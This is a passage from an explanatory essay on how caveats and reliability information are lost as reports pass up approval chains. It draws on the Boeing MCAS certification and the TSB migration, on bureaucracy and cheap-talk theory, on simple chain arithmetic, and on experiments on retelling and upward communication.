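This affected the condition attached to the rating, because pilots now had to recognise a fault in a system that most of them had never heard of. Boeing argued that the fault would look like a runaway stabilizer, an emergency that pilots already trained for. But the NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The pilots on the two fatal flights, and on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, did not respond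 as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing also influenced how the FAA understood the software. At a meeting in 2013, a group of its employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and an authorized representative agreed. Boeing's tracking database lists the cost of changed manuals and training as the problem to solve. The description was technically accurate and no senior official attended the meeting, but few cases offer such direct evidence that a technical description was worded for commercial reasons.

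According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA thought MCAS was a modification that would activate only in limited conditions, so its engineers did not examine it closely. The international panel found that the FAA "was not completely unaware" of the software but had received the information in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports the panel's conclusion that the documents sent to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (Polek, 2019) also quotes the panel's criticism of the agency's "limited involvement".

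The FAA originally planned to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS itself. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. So when the FAA issued the certificate two months later, it was relying on Boeing's approval of both.

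Boeing told the committee in September 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS. The company argued that its employees had repeatedly named the software to the FAA and called it new, that it had told the agency MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version in flight tests. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS, including some that described it as new. After the first crash, an FAA review that the agency never finalised found gaps in the information Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules.

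Boeing's reply shows that the regulator had heard of MCAS, but it does not account for the slow reaction in the simulator or the missing failure analysis. The international panel believed that full details would probably have led the FAA to demand a formal paper on how MCAS used the stabilizer, and that the paper would probably have exposed the danger. One pilot's slow reaction was a good reason to test more pilots, though weak evidence for redesigning an aircraft. The FAA could not ask for more tests without knowing about the result. The panel could find no studies that supported the FAA's own guidance on how fast pilots react.

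### From "will be ready" to "ready" at TSB

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on computers belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid to take over TSB in 2015 and planned to move TSB to a version of Sabadell's own system. SABIS, a Sabadell subsidiary, built the new platform and was to operate it. TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, telephone and branch services failed, and TSB did not return to normal until December. Up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*.

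The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) lets us follow the wording of the assurances. The authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. Its notice concerns Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, who was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS. SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors and considered four of them critical.

| Date in 2018 | Who assured whom | What they stated | Caveats at this level |
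|---|---|---|---|
| 4–10 April | Four critical subcontractors to SABIS | They were prepared for migration | Three of the four listed unfinished tasks or tests |
| 5 April | SABIS to Abarca | It expected no cause for concern about being ready by 19 April | Some tests unfinished; one subcontractor yet to confirm |
| 17 April | Abarca to the board | SABIS "is prepared" and "will be ready" to meet its remaining obligations | None |

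The Prudential Regulation Authority described the confirmations from SABIS and the subcontractors as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation" rather than statements about completed work. Abarca's paragraph began by stating as fact that SABIS was prepared. The only basis given in the next sentence was SABIS's confirmation that it would have done what it had promised. He added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

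Abarca knew that some tests had been unfinished when SABIS wrote to him. On 17 April, the day before the board considered the migration, SABIS completed the tests mentioned in its letter, so he could have asked for a new letter reporting the results. He did not do so, or check whether SABIS had examined the subcontractors' assurances critically. SABIS had asked for them on 4 April and passed on three of them by the next day, which left little time for scrutiny.

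The board received a 972-page memorandum with a recommendation to go ahead. It included attestations from the other executives about their own departments and opinions from the risk and audit teams, but not SABIS's letter. Staff had uploaded the letter to an online data room with the other evidence, but a director who read Abarca's paragraph had no particular reason to look for it there. The board relied on Abarca to tell it whether SABIS itself was ready.

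An approver can act on a prediction if they can wait for the outcome or reverse the decision. TSB was giving up both options. On 10 April the board met to decide whether to give Lloyds notice, which would end TSB's right to a copy of the old system. The last critical subcontractor sent its confirmation the same day. After the migration, returning to Lloyds' computers would be practically impossible.

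The chief risk officer had already warned the board in October 2017 that TSB still could not understand the risks it ran through SABIS and its subcontractors. Several services that moved to the new platform early, including cash machines and the mobile app, had also suffered faults, yet TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could manage the rest.

TSB commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. The firm's 2019 report concluded that the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS was not ready to operate it. Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds* also quotes the report's criticism that the board failed to put "certain additional common sense challenges" to the executives. Consultants produced more than 40 reports on parts of the programme, but Computer Weekly reported that Slaughter and May found the board took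 no independent advice on the project as a whole.

A more specific omission concerned the two new data centres. Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) includes a reply from Paul Pester, then TSB's chief executive, that if the findings were right, SABIS had tested only one of the centres and "this decision was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board". Pester had an obvious interest in blaming the supplier, but TSB itself accepted, according to BBC News, that testing both might have revealed the faults in advance. If Pester is right, this omission probably mattered more than the caveats missing from Abarca's paragraph. The regulator traced the breakdown to faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and did not link it to any particular task on the subcontractors' lists.

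TSB's chairman, Richard Meddings, apologised to customers but thought the report "doesn't paint the full picture". TSB (2019) stressed that the conclusions were Slaughter and May's own and pointed to changes it had since made in its leadership and management.

### Summary, commercial interest and unread evidence

Shortening caused part of the loss at TSB. Abarca reduced a letter to a paragraph and left out the unfinished tests. But shortening does not explain why a prediction was restated as fact, because "expects to be prepared" is only two words longer than "is prepared". Length was not the obstacle at Boeing either, since each coordination sheet covered the slow reaction in a single sentence.

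The evidence for commercial interest is strongest at Boeing, whose staff recorded cost as a reason for describing MCAS as they did. They recorded no such reason for deciding not to tell the FAA about the simulator test, so cost may not have been the motive there. BAE had an interest in finishing a contract, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately kept silent about the open hazards. At TSB, the commercial interest is easier to identify than its effect. Sabadell had bought the bank partly for the savings from migration, and Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB. The regulator found that TSB relied too much on SABIS because both belonged to the same group, but it made no finding that Abarca had acted dishonestly or recklessly.

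QinetiQ is the clearest example of an endorser that did not read the evidence. Its signature should have protected the ministry from omissions like BAE's, but both endorsements rested on the same presentation, so together they gave little more assurance than one. Abarca had read SABIS's letter but had not checked what it was based on. The FAA did read earlier versions of the MCAS safety analyses and sent one back, but then let Boeing approve the final text.

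These causes also depended on one another. BAE could leave a false impression at a meeting only because its listeners had not read the reports, and Boeing's description of MCAS would have mattered less if the regulator had examined the whole system.

Regulators still have reason to delegate. The FAA cannot employ enough engineers to repeat Boeing's work, and Boeing's staff know the aircraft better. But the authorized representatives who act for the FAA are employed by Boeing, which has reasons to prefer a reassuring answer. One representative asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in June 2016 raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. These were the right questions, and they came two years before the first crash. Colleagues responded with reassurances that were wrong in at least one respect, and the concerns never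 reached the FAA. In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### Holding signatories to account

One remedy is to hold people accountable for the claims they sign. British banks must name a senior manager for each important area of their business, and that manager must take reasonable steps to ensure it complies with the rules. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take such steps. The fine was originally £116,600, or 15 per cent of his annual income of about £777,000, but the authority reduced it by 30 per cent because he agreed to settle. The regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, of which the authority's share was £18.9 million, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT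 migration in 2018* (2023).

The notice sets a demanding standard for anyone who passes on a supplier's assurance. The law firm Freshfields reads it as implying that Abarca should have investigated further and challenged SABIS, especially after the earlier faults. He could not rely on the fact that the subcontractors had signed suitable contracts. Other managers who take the case seriously have a personal reason to ask which tests are unfinished before they sign.

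They could also respond by signing more cautiously worded statements. Most of Abarca's paragraph only reported what SABIS had told him, and a manager who fears a fine might use more of that wording without checking anything. A personal penalty also tends to fall on whoever signed last for the firm, who may not be the person who first left something out. Pester's complaint about the data centres, if correct, concerns a decision that SABIS made.

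Accountability was less settled in the other two cases. Bruxelles2 reported that Haddon-Cave held about ten people responsible, five from the ministry and five from BAE and QinetiQ. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and a structure of "duty holders", named officers personally responsible for the safety of the aircraft under their command. In the United States, prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud over what he had told the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A fraud trial has to establish whether the defendant meant to deceive, while the British banking regulator had only to show that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps, which is much easier to prove when information is lost through carelessness or misplaced trust.

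## Why would each level of approval lose information, and when would it help?

Reports can lose information through deliberate silence, as at BAE, or through misplaced trust, as at TSB. Organisation theorists and economists have tried to explain both kinds of loss, and only some of their explanations require bad faith. Economists have also made the strongest argument for having more than one level of approval.

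### Limited attention

A manager with twenty test reports cannot forward all the data to a superior who has twenty such managers, so the manager forwards a conclusion. March and Simon named this step uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958). Whoever turns the evidence into a conclusion gains a lot of influence, even if they are quite junior. In the railway example, the engineering manager probably had more say than the chief executive in how much the missing wet-rail trials would matter.

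Settling on one estimate despite doubt is also useful. A railway needs one opening date, because ticket sales, driver training and the timetable all depend on it. If each department made its own estimate of when the brakes would be ready, every estimate might be reasonable, but the railway could still train drivers for a November opening and sell tickets for a March one. *Designing aligned autonomy*, a newsletter article on how companies coordinate, quotes Simon's argument that departments may do better with one agreed set of assumptions, even when the uncertainty would justify several. But a planning assumption can look just like a finding once two offices have forwarded it.

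Specialists also have to translate for outsiders. In an Econlib essay on experts inside organisations, the author recalls telling students in Louisiana that a snowstorm with 85-mile-an-hour winds was a "hurricane with snow". The students understood how serious the storm was, but anyone who heard the phrase from them might have taken it literally.

A chapter by Huber and Richard Daft in *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (Huber, 1986) describes four things that busy offices do with messages: send them to some units and not others, delay them, summarise them, or modify their meaning. Information can therefore fail to reach the people who need it even if nobody changes the wording. For example, news of the seal damage on shuttle flight 51-D never reached any readiness review. Huber also notes that researchers have written very little about summaries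 that work, perhaps because success is less "titillating" than distortion. As a result, most of what we know about reporting chains comes from their failures.

The psychologist Donald Campbell studied the mistakes people make as links in a communication system. According to the encyclopedia entry *Campbell, Donald Thomas*, information theory inspired this work, which he published in 1958. Campbell was interested in systematic errors, which go in the same direction each time and so add up, unlike random static on a telephone line, whose effects partly cancel out.

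Huber quotes several systematic biases in how people pass on messages. People working near the limit of their capacity simplify the message and lose detail. To make their reports coherent, people leave out remembered details that do not seem to fit and invent others to fill the gaps. Their reports also drift towards their own attitudes. They make new messages resemble earlier ones, which Campbell called "probably the most pervasive of the systematic biases". A reviewer who has read ten reports of harmless O-ring erosion is likely to take the eleventh for another of the same, even if the gas got further this time and nobody benefits from the mistake.

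An order that went down a chain of command in Vietnam in 1967 shows how such changes can add up. In Huber's account, the division headquarters forbade the burning of hamlets on any occasion. The brigade told the battalion not to burn any unless it was absolutely convinced that the Viet Cong were inside. The battalion told the infantry company to burn the hamlet if it thought any Viet Cong were there, and the company commander told the troops to burn it down. The brigade had added an exception, the battalion had turned it into an instruction with a weaker standard of proof, and the commander had dropped the remaining condition. Huber got the story second-hand, and it is suspiciously neat. But the regional command in Afghanistan dropped a qualification in much the same way when it called CM1 units "independent" without mentioning coalition help.

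### Self-interest

Other theorists start from officials' career incentives. Gordon Tullock, an economist who had worked for nine years in the US Foreign Service, published *The Politics of Bureaucracy* in 1965. According to Mises Wire's *Why the Bureaucracy Keeps Getting Bigger*, he objected that the usual defence of hierarchy takes for granted each official's incentive to pass up the truth. In that defence, each rank picks out the most important information from the rank below, until the president receives two pages that distil the work of thousands of people. Haeffele and Hobson, writing for Econlib, explain that Tullock doubted this incentive because a government office has no profits by which to judge its staff. Supervisors rely instead on seniority, popularity and flattery, so employees learn to agree with them.

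*A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) turned similar ideas into a list of predictions. Officials "inevitably distort" what they relay, and under common conditions these distortions accumulate with each level instead of correcting one another. The people at the top of an organisation with many levels may therefore get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. The organisation will also tend to choose policies that allow too little for uncertainty, especially when time is short.

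The paper is itself heavily condensed. Downs had written about 180,000 words, but the American Economic Association allowed him 3,300, so he printed the hypotheses "denuded of all explanatory material". The full theory appeared in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

Some of Downs's officials are careerists, either "climbers" who want promotion or "conservers" who want security, while others are loyal to a policy, an organisation or society as a whole. Even among careerists, self-interest may not always make reports more optimistic. A climber has reason to drop a caveat that would hold up the boss's project, while a conserver may prefer to add one, because few people lose their jobs over an unnecessary warning.

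McKee (2008), in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*, traces the distortion to the top of the organisation. Senior officials decide which threats to study, what data to pay for and what kind of work earns promotion. Analysts who compete for promotion have reason to select and interpret data in line with the senior view. They also avoid challenging it, because they can lose their position over a mistake and gain little from a success. If McKee is right, passing reports up more faithfully would change little, since they already match the senior view when analysts first write them. McKee's account explains why analysts overstated conclusions in the Iraq estimate better than it explains why officials later removed the footnote from the public version.

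Tullock and Downs wrote mainly about government, whereas Boeing and TSB were companies. Haeffele and Hobson stress that companies face the discipline of profit and loss, which has no equivalent in an agency. But Downs counts a firm's employee as a bureaucrat if nobody can value that person's output on a market, and a safety assessment fits this description. Airlines paid Boeing for aircraft, and none paid separately for an honest rating of MCAS. Stockfisch, in a RAND report on US defence management, thought the quality of the department's information could not improve until people recognised how incentives affected it.

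Inattention and self-interest should distort reports in different ways. A hurried manager should drop good news about as often as bad, and drop more of both when there is more to read, while a self-interested manager should keep the good news. The Defense Department twice listed unassessed Afghan police units at the lowest level, which made its own program look worse, so that looks like inattention. At TSB, a prediction was reported as fact, which lack of time can hardly explain. The biases Campbell described make the two causes harder to tell apart, because a manager who sincerely expects good news will also remember more of it. Either inattention or self-interest could explain most of the cases.

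### The arithmetic of a chain

If each level passes on half of what it receives, 1/64 of the original material is left after six transfers. This is a serious problem if the levels choose what to keep at random, but it may help the final approver if they keep the information the approver needs to decide.

If a caveat has an 80 per cent chance of being passed on at each of four transfers, it reaches the final approver 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The approver therefore misses it more often than not, even though each level is fairly reliable.

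A yes-or-no message can also turn into its opposite. If each of four transfers has a 10 per cent chance of flipping the message, it arrives wrong about 30 per cent of the time. At least one flip occurs in 34 per cent of cases, but in about 5 per cent of all cases the flips cancel out. These rates are illustrative, but experimenters have measured real ones.

| Transfers | Material left if each level keeps half | Chance that the caveat arrives | Chance that the yes-or-no message is wrong |
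|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 18% |
| 4 | 6% | 41% | 30% |
| 6 | 2% | 26% | 37% |

Tullock called this problem "whispering down the lane". He wrote, in a passage quoted by Haeffele and Hobson, that error would increase "exponentially" with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. The last column does not support his claim about the number of people. The error grows by smaller and smaller steps towards 50 per cent, at which point the message is no better than a coin toss. The part of the message that survives shrinks exponentially. His claim about complexity is better supported. If a report has three caveats, each with the same 80 per cent chance of surviving each transfer, all three reach the top of a four-transfer chain only 7 per cent of the time.

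A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets a limit on what later levels can do about this. If a level sees only what the previous level sent, nothing it does can increase the information that the report contains about the original facts. In symbols, let X be the true condition of the brakes, Y the test team's report and Z a summary that a manager writes from Y alone. Then

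I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much, on average, one quantity reveals about another. In the yes-or-no example, if both answers are equally likely at the start, the message contains 0.53 bits of information after one transfer and 0.12 bits after four. (One bit is the full answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.) However clever the analysts at the fourth level are, they cannot get back to 0.53 by studying the message.

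The two sides of the inequality are equal when the summary keeps everything in the report that bears on the condition of the brakes, so shortening does not have to lose anything that matters. Downs was more pessimistic, writing that "significant distortion will occur" when many officials each condense a message before passing it on (quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6*, 1999). This may be a fair prediction about officials, but the distortion does not follow from condensation alone. The theorem also does not account for the effort of reading. A chief executive with ten minutes may learn more from a good summary than from the 200 pages behind it.

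The multiplication in the table depends on assumptions that often fail in real chains. It treats every level as equally likely to lose the caveat, but most losses may happen at one step. For example, the warning about cold after flight 51-C made it through two of Marshall's boards but was missing from the Level I charts.

This calculation also treats all caveats alike. Suppose instead that half of them always survive, while the other half are fragile and have a 60 per cent chance at each transfer. The average survival rate at the first transfer is still 80 per cent. After four transfers, 56 per cent of all caveats arrive, compared with 41 per cent when every caveat has the same 80 per cent chance, but only 13 per cent of the fragile ones do. An approver could see plenty of caveats and conclude that the chain works, while hardly ever seeing a fragile one. Boisjoly's worry about cold was probably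 fragile because he could not put a number on it.

Finally, the inequality holds only if each level knows nothing beyond what it received from below. A manager who has heard about the same valve from another supplier can add information, and an approver can telephone the test team. Downs argued that duplicate channels and ways around the middle levels look wasteful, but that senior officials need them to find out how much the official channel distorts information. If two chains are independent and each has a 41 per cent chance of delivering a caveat, at least one will deliver it 65 per cent of the time. The special briefing on the shuttle's seals in August 1985 was not an independent channel, because it came from Thiokol and Marshall, which also supplied the readiness reviews.

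### Reports from people who want a different decision

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed why a reader who knows that a report is slanted cannot recover everything the writer knew by correcting for the slant. In their model, a sender has information that a receiver lacks, and sends a message that the receiver cannot check. Sending the message does not itself affect either party's payoff. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. They want somewhat different decisions, and the receiver knows this.

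Suppose the railway's brakes need between 0 and 100 more days of testing, with every length equally likely. Only the engineering manager knows the number. The chief executive wants to order exactly that many days, but the manager is keen to open the line and would prefer ten fewer. Each of them dislikes going over their preferred number as much as falling short of it by the same amount.

If the chief executive believed exact figures, a manager whose brakes needed 50 days would write "40". If the chief executive expected this and added ten days to every figure, the manager would write "30", so no exact report is stable.

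Two broad categories are stable, "under 70 days" and "over 70 days". The chief executive orders 35 days, the middle of the range, when the manager reports "under 70", and 85 days when the manager reports "over 70". A manager whose brakes need 75 days would like 65 but can only get 35 or 85. Since 85 is closer to 65, the manager does best by truthfully reporting "over 70". The boundary falls at 70 because a manager whose brakes need exactly 70 days wants 60, which is halfway between the two orders.

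The number of categories depends on how far apart the manager's and the chief executive's wishes are. If the manager wanted only one day fewer than the chief executive, as many as seven categories could be stable. If the gap were 25 days or more, no message would be informative, and the chief executive would order 50 days whatever the manager wrote.

Nobody in this example is fooled, and the chief executive orders the right amount of testing on average, but brakes that need five days and brakes that need 65 both get 35 days. This hurts the manager too. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the sender learns the facts, both sides would prefer the finest stable set of categories, and that the receiver does better as their interests get closer. In 2021, Kono and Kandori found incorrect statements in the proof that these category-based outcomes exist, but the theorem was correct and they supplied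 a valid proof.

The Pentagon staff who knew that unit reports were inflated were in a position like the chief executive's. But not every coarse scale is evidence for the theory. The US Army fixed its four readiness categories in advance, and it had ordinary reasons to want a short scale.

The model also assumes that the sender loses nothing by sending a false message, which is not true of a signed certificate. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second kind of message, in which the sender loses something by misreporting. As that loss gets very small, the model comes arbitrarily close to one with only the first kind. This suggests that a signature adds little if nobody checks it. A personal fine like Abarca's raises the cost of signing a careless statement, but it may do less to make a manager volunteer a caveat that no form requires.

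A longer chain adds the interests of the people in the middle. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* analyses a minister who can hear from a junior official only through a senior official, who has their own aims. If the minister does not know how the junior's interests differ, the best choice may be to let a knowledgeable senior decide. A final approver who depends on filtered advice can therefore sometimes do more harm than good by keeping the decision. This holds only if the senior official's interests are reasonably close to the minister's. In a safety decision they may not be, because the person who knows the most often also has a deadline to meet.

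In some extensions of the model, a little random garbling leaves people better off. A reader who knows that a message may be garbled reacts to it less strongly, so the writer has less to gain from exaggerating. This is a poor reason to add a careless level of management, because the benefit depends on the reader knowing how often messages are garbled.

### When a second reviewer helps

Levels of approval exist largely because individual reviewers make mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human fallibility and economic organization*, start from the view that "to err is human" and examine how different organisations combine people's errors. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), they compare a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if every level accepts it, with what they call a polyarchy, where any one of several people can approve a project even if another has refused it.

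Suppose a reviewer passes 80 per cent of sound systems and 30 per cent of unsafe ones. If a second reviewer with the same record judges independently and both must agree, 64 per cent of sound systems pass (0.8 × 0.8) and 9 per cent of unsafe ones (0.3 × 0.3). If either can approve alone, which Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, 96 per cent of sound systems pass, but so do 51 per cent of unsafe ones. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour a polyarchy more plausible, but they were writing about economic projects in general. Launching an unsafe spacecraft may kill the crew, a far greater loss than the money an investor loses on a bad shop.

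The second reviewer therefore stops more unsafe systems but also holds back more sound ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 systems are sound and 20 are unsafe. One reviewer passes 64 sound systems and 6 unsafe ones, while two reviewers pass about 51 sound systems and 2 unsafe ones. The second reviewer stops about 4 more unsafe systems and holds back about 13 more sound ones, which is worthwhile if launching an unsafe system is more than about three times as bad as holding back a sound one. A third reviewer would stop only about one more unsafe system and hold back about ten more sound ones, so launching an unsafe system would have to be more than about eight times as bad. These calculations leave out the reviewers' time. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) includes it when working out the best size for each kind of organisation.

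All of this depends on the second reviewer seeing the evidence. Suppose the first reviewer forwards only the word "ready" for each system that passes. The second reviewer then sees the same label on all 70 systems and cannot tell the 6 unsafe ones from the 64 sound ones. Approving them all leaves the pass rates at 80 per cent for sound systems and 30 per cent for unsafe ones, the same as with no second level. Rejecting some at random stops sound and unsafe systems in equal proportion, so an approved system is as likely to be unsafe as before. This follows from the data-processing inequality, however skilled the second reviewer is.

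The second signature can also make matters worse, because it looks like independent confirmation. If the second reviewer has only endorsed the first one's word, nearly 9 per cent of the approved systems would be unsafe, but an approver who counts the two signatures as independent reviews would expect about 3 per cent. McKee describes the same mistake in intelligence work, where analysts become overconfident when they count repeated copies of an observation as new data. QinetiQ's endorsement of the Nimrod safety case had this effect.

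Access to the evidence does not guarantee independence either. Two engineers who both believe that an old aircraft is "safe anyway" may read the same file and overlook the same fire risk. If they made identical mistakes on every system, the pair would again pass 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. Most real pairs probably pass between 9 and 30 per cent. A second reviewer with different training or a different employer should lower that figure, but may also know less about the system.

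The second reviewer doesn't have to examine every system, either. According to Haeffele and Hobson, Tullock suggested that random checks without warning in a large office would discourage office politics and keep the cost of monitoring low. If the second reviewer fully examines a random half of the systems and approves the rest without examining them, 19.5 per cent of unsafe systems and 72 per cent of sound ones pass. This gives half the extra protection of a full second review for half the work. The first reviewer may also take more care if they cannot predict which files the second will check.

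## How much loss have experiments and field studies measured?

Those calculations used invented survival rates. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) measured actual rates for information similar to a grade and its caveats in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*. More than 5,000 people took part in their online experiments. Some listened to a one-minute spoken forecast about an economic variable and recorded a voice message passing it on. Others heard either an original forecast or a retelling and reported what they believed.

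The researchers varied the claim (whether the variable would rise or fall) and its reliability, which they signalled through cautious or confident wording and, in some versions, the speaker's credentials, fluency and sources. They then measured how much each difference still affected listeners after a retelling. Among people who heard the originals, switching from a low forecast to a high one shifted beliefs about the claim by 1.37 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the usual spread of answers). Among people who heard retellings, the shift was 0.88, about a third smaller. For reliability, the shift fell from 1.18 to 0.12, a loss of about 90 per cent.

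So a single retelling nearly erased the difference between well-founded and shaky forecasts. A later version of the paper, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026), more cautiously describes information about reliability as being lost "more than twice as much" as the claim itself.

Retelling made poorly supported forecasts sound more reliable and well-supported ones sound less reliable, by similar amounts, so the loss was not biased toward optimism. If the same happens in an approval chain, reports on a thoroughly tested brake and a barely tested one will seem about equally trustworthy when they reach the chief executive.

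Shortening explains little of this loss. The retellings averaged 114 words, about half the length of the originals, and only about a third mentioned reliability at all. But the longest tenth were about as long as the originals, and fewer than 30 per cent of those mentioned it. People used the extra length to say more about the forecast.

The main results were the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with forecasts that included a percentage estimate and a percentage confidence level. If Gray's officers had written "30 per cent" in 1961, McNamara would have understood them better, but Bissell could still have left the figure out.

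### Why people left out the reliability

Graeber and colleagues tested several explanations for the loss of reliability information. Participants rated reliability about as important as the claim. When the researchers paid them explicitly and equally for passing on both, participants still lost about 70 per cent of the reliability information, against 30 per cent for the claim. Given the choice, most preferred to have their bonus depend on reliability, because they expected it to be easier to convey. They could also report it accurately when asked afterwards, so they had not forgotten it.

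The speakers hadn't thought of the claim's reliability while they were talking. When the researchers put a reminder on the recording screen to communicate both the claim and its reliability, the two were lost to the same extent.

This is encouraging, because a reminder takes almost no effort to add. A form with separate fields for the grade and the confidence in it might have the same effect. But the participants saw the reminder during a short, unfamiliar task, whereas advisers in northern Afghanistan had a space for comments on every assessment and commonly filled it with "yes" or "no".

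In a large collection of British conversations, people who requested information almost never asked explicitly how reliable it was, so they get little everyday practice in asking. When a question did hint at reliability, the answer was more likely to mention it. This suggests that an approver who asks "How sure are you, and why?" will learn more than one who asks "Is it ready?"

The words people used to express reliability in those conversations were also about 40 per cent more alike than the words they used to state the claims. People say "maybe" and "I'm quite sure" about almost anything, which may make a particular "maybe" harder to recall. A specific caveat such as "dry rails only" should therefore be passed on more often than "moderate confidence", although the experiments did not compare the two.

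The participants were strangers whose careers were not at stake and who had no reason to prefer a favourable forecast. They also spoke from memory, while a manager writing a certificate can reread the report it is based on, so the results probably apply better to briefings, like the one Lucas received at 5 a.m. before the Challenger launch, than to signed documents. But written reports can lose information too. Graeber and colleagues cite a 2014 RAND study of the Iraq estimate, which found that qualifiers disappeared from the executive summary and that the conclusions were "treated increasingly definitively" as the draft moved up the intelligence chain. This loss occurred inside the classified process and is separate from the deletions officials made for the public white paper.

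### Telling people what they want to hear

A subordinate often knows which answer the boss would prefer. In *Transmission of Attitude-Relevant Information Through a Communication Chain*, Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) studied how knowing a listener's opinion affects the summary a person gives that listener. They tested one link at a time rather than a whole chain.

In the first experiment, 96 female students, all in favour of legalising marijuana, heard a neutral talk on the subject. Each then unexpectedly had to summarise it for a partner, actually a recorded voice, who seemed either to favour or to oppose legalisation. Judges who did not know the partner's opinion listened to each summary and guessed what position the original talk had taken.

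When students gave their summaries immediately, the partner's opinion made no clear difference. After about 12 minutes of listening to other talks, their summaries leaned towards the partner's side. A further experiment with another 96 women and a 23-minute delay had the same result. The delay may matter because a vaguer memory is easier to slant. If so, people who write up a review the following week are at more risk of slanting it than those who take notes at the time.

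The researchers also counted the arguments for and against legalisation in each summary and found that the partner's opinion made no difference to the counts. The slant showed only in the overall impression. This is a problem for studies of approval chains that track which items pass from one document to the next, as much of the evidence on Challenger does, because a report can keep every item and still give the next reader a different view of the risk.

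People may slant their summaries because listeners dislike the bearer of bad news. In another of the experiments, 24 students who favoured legalisation gave lower ratings to speakers who had summarised a message against it, even though the students knew the speakers had not chosen the message. But Manis and colleagues found no sign that people slanted their summaries more for a partner they expected to like. Their attempt to make partners seem likeable or unlikeable had only partly worked, so this result does not rule out a wish to please.

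They also describe an experiment by the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, who named the reluctance to pass on unpleasant messages the "MUM effect". Participants overheard a request for another person to phone home about very good or very bad news. When that person arrived, nearly all the participants mentioned the call, but they were less likely to say that the news was bad than to say that it was good. Similarly, an approver may hear that engineers "had a discussion about the seals" without hearing that the news was bad.

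These were brief encounters between people who did not work together. Surveys of employees come closer to real working relationships with bosses, but their results are less consistent. According to *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*, a review from the Project Management Institute, Athanassiades (1973) found in two occupational groups that people distorted upward messages more if they wanted promotion more or felt less secure. O'Reilly (1978) found only weak support for the link with ambition and concluded that ambition mattered little, as did a 1977 study of four organisations.

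The evidence on trust is stronger. Several studies, including work by O'Reilly and Roberts in 1974, linked trust in a superior to more open and accurate communication. Trust may make people candid, but the link could also arise because bosses earn trust by taking bad news well, or because employees with nothing bad to report find their bosses easier to trust.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, called the evidence on filtering inconsistent. They interviewed 40 full-time employees from various industries, and 85 per cent reported keeping silent about problems at work, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. That figure measures the share of employees who had kept silent, not the share of information lost, since someone who kept quiet about one problem may have reported many others.

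### Ideas in a consumer goods company

The organisation's hierarchy was a reason for silence in only 20 per cent of the cases in those interviews. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) uses a company's records to examine whether more hierarchy changes what managers send upward.

The company, based in Europe, had about 50,000 employees. In 2006 it invited all of them to submit ideas for improving its products and processes, usually in about 50 words. A middle manager read each idea and could reject it, pursue it locally, send it to more senior managers to consider for the whole company, or both pursue it locally and send it on. The middle managers sent roughly a third of the ideas to more senior managers. The analysis covered 9,765 assessments by 110 managers.

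Managers in business units with steeper hierarchies passed fewer ideas up. The researchers estimated that adding one manager at a unit's second-highest level would reduce the number by roughly 10 per cent, after allowing for the length and subject of the idea, the size of the unit, and the age and experience of the people involved. Steepness had no visible effect on which ideas managers kept for local use, so these managers do not seem to have been harsher judges in general.

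Sah and Stiglitz's theory predicts the opposite, since a manager can more safely send up doubtful cases when a superior will recheck them. But the estimate is less certain than the large sample makes it seem. The company had only three main business units, and the researchers measured steepness for each unit, not each manager. They therefore had to separate the effect of steepness from that of size by comparing only three hierarchies. Any other difference between the units, such as how well an idea from one product line suited the rest of the company, could account for part of the result.

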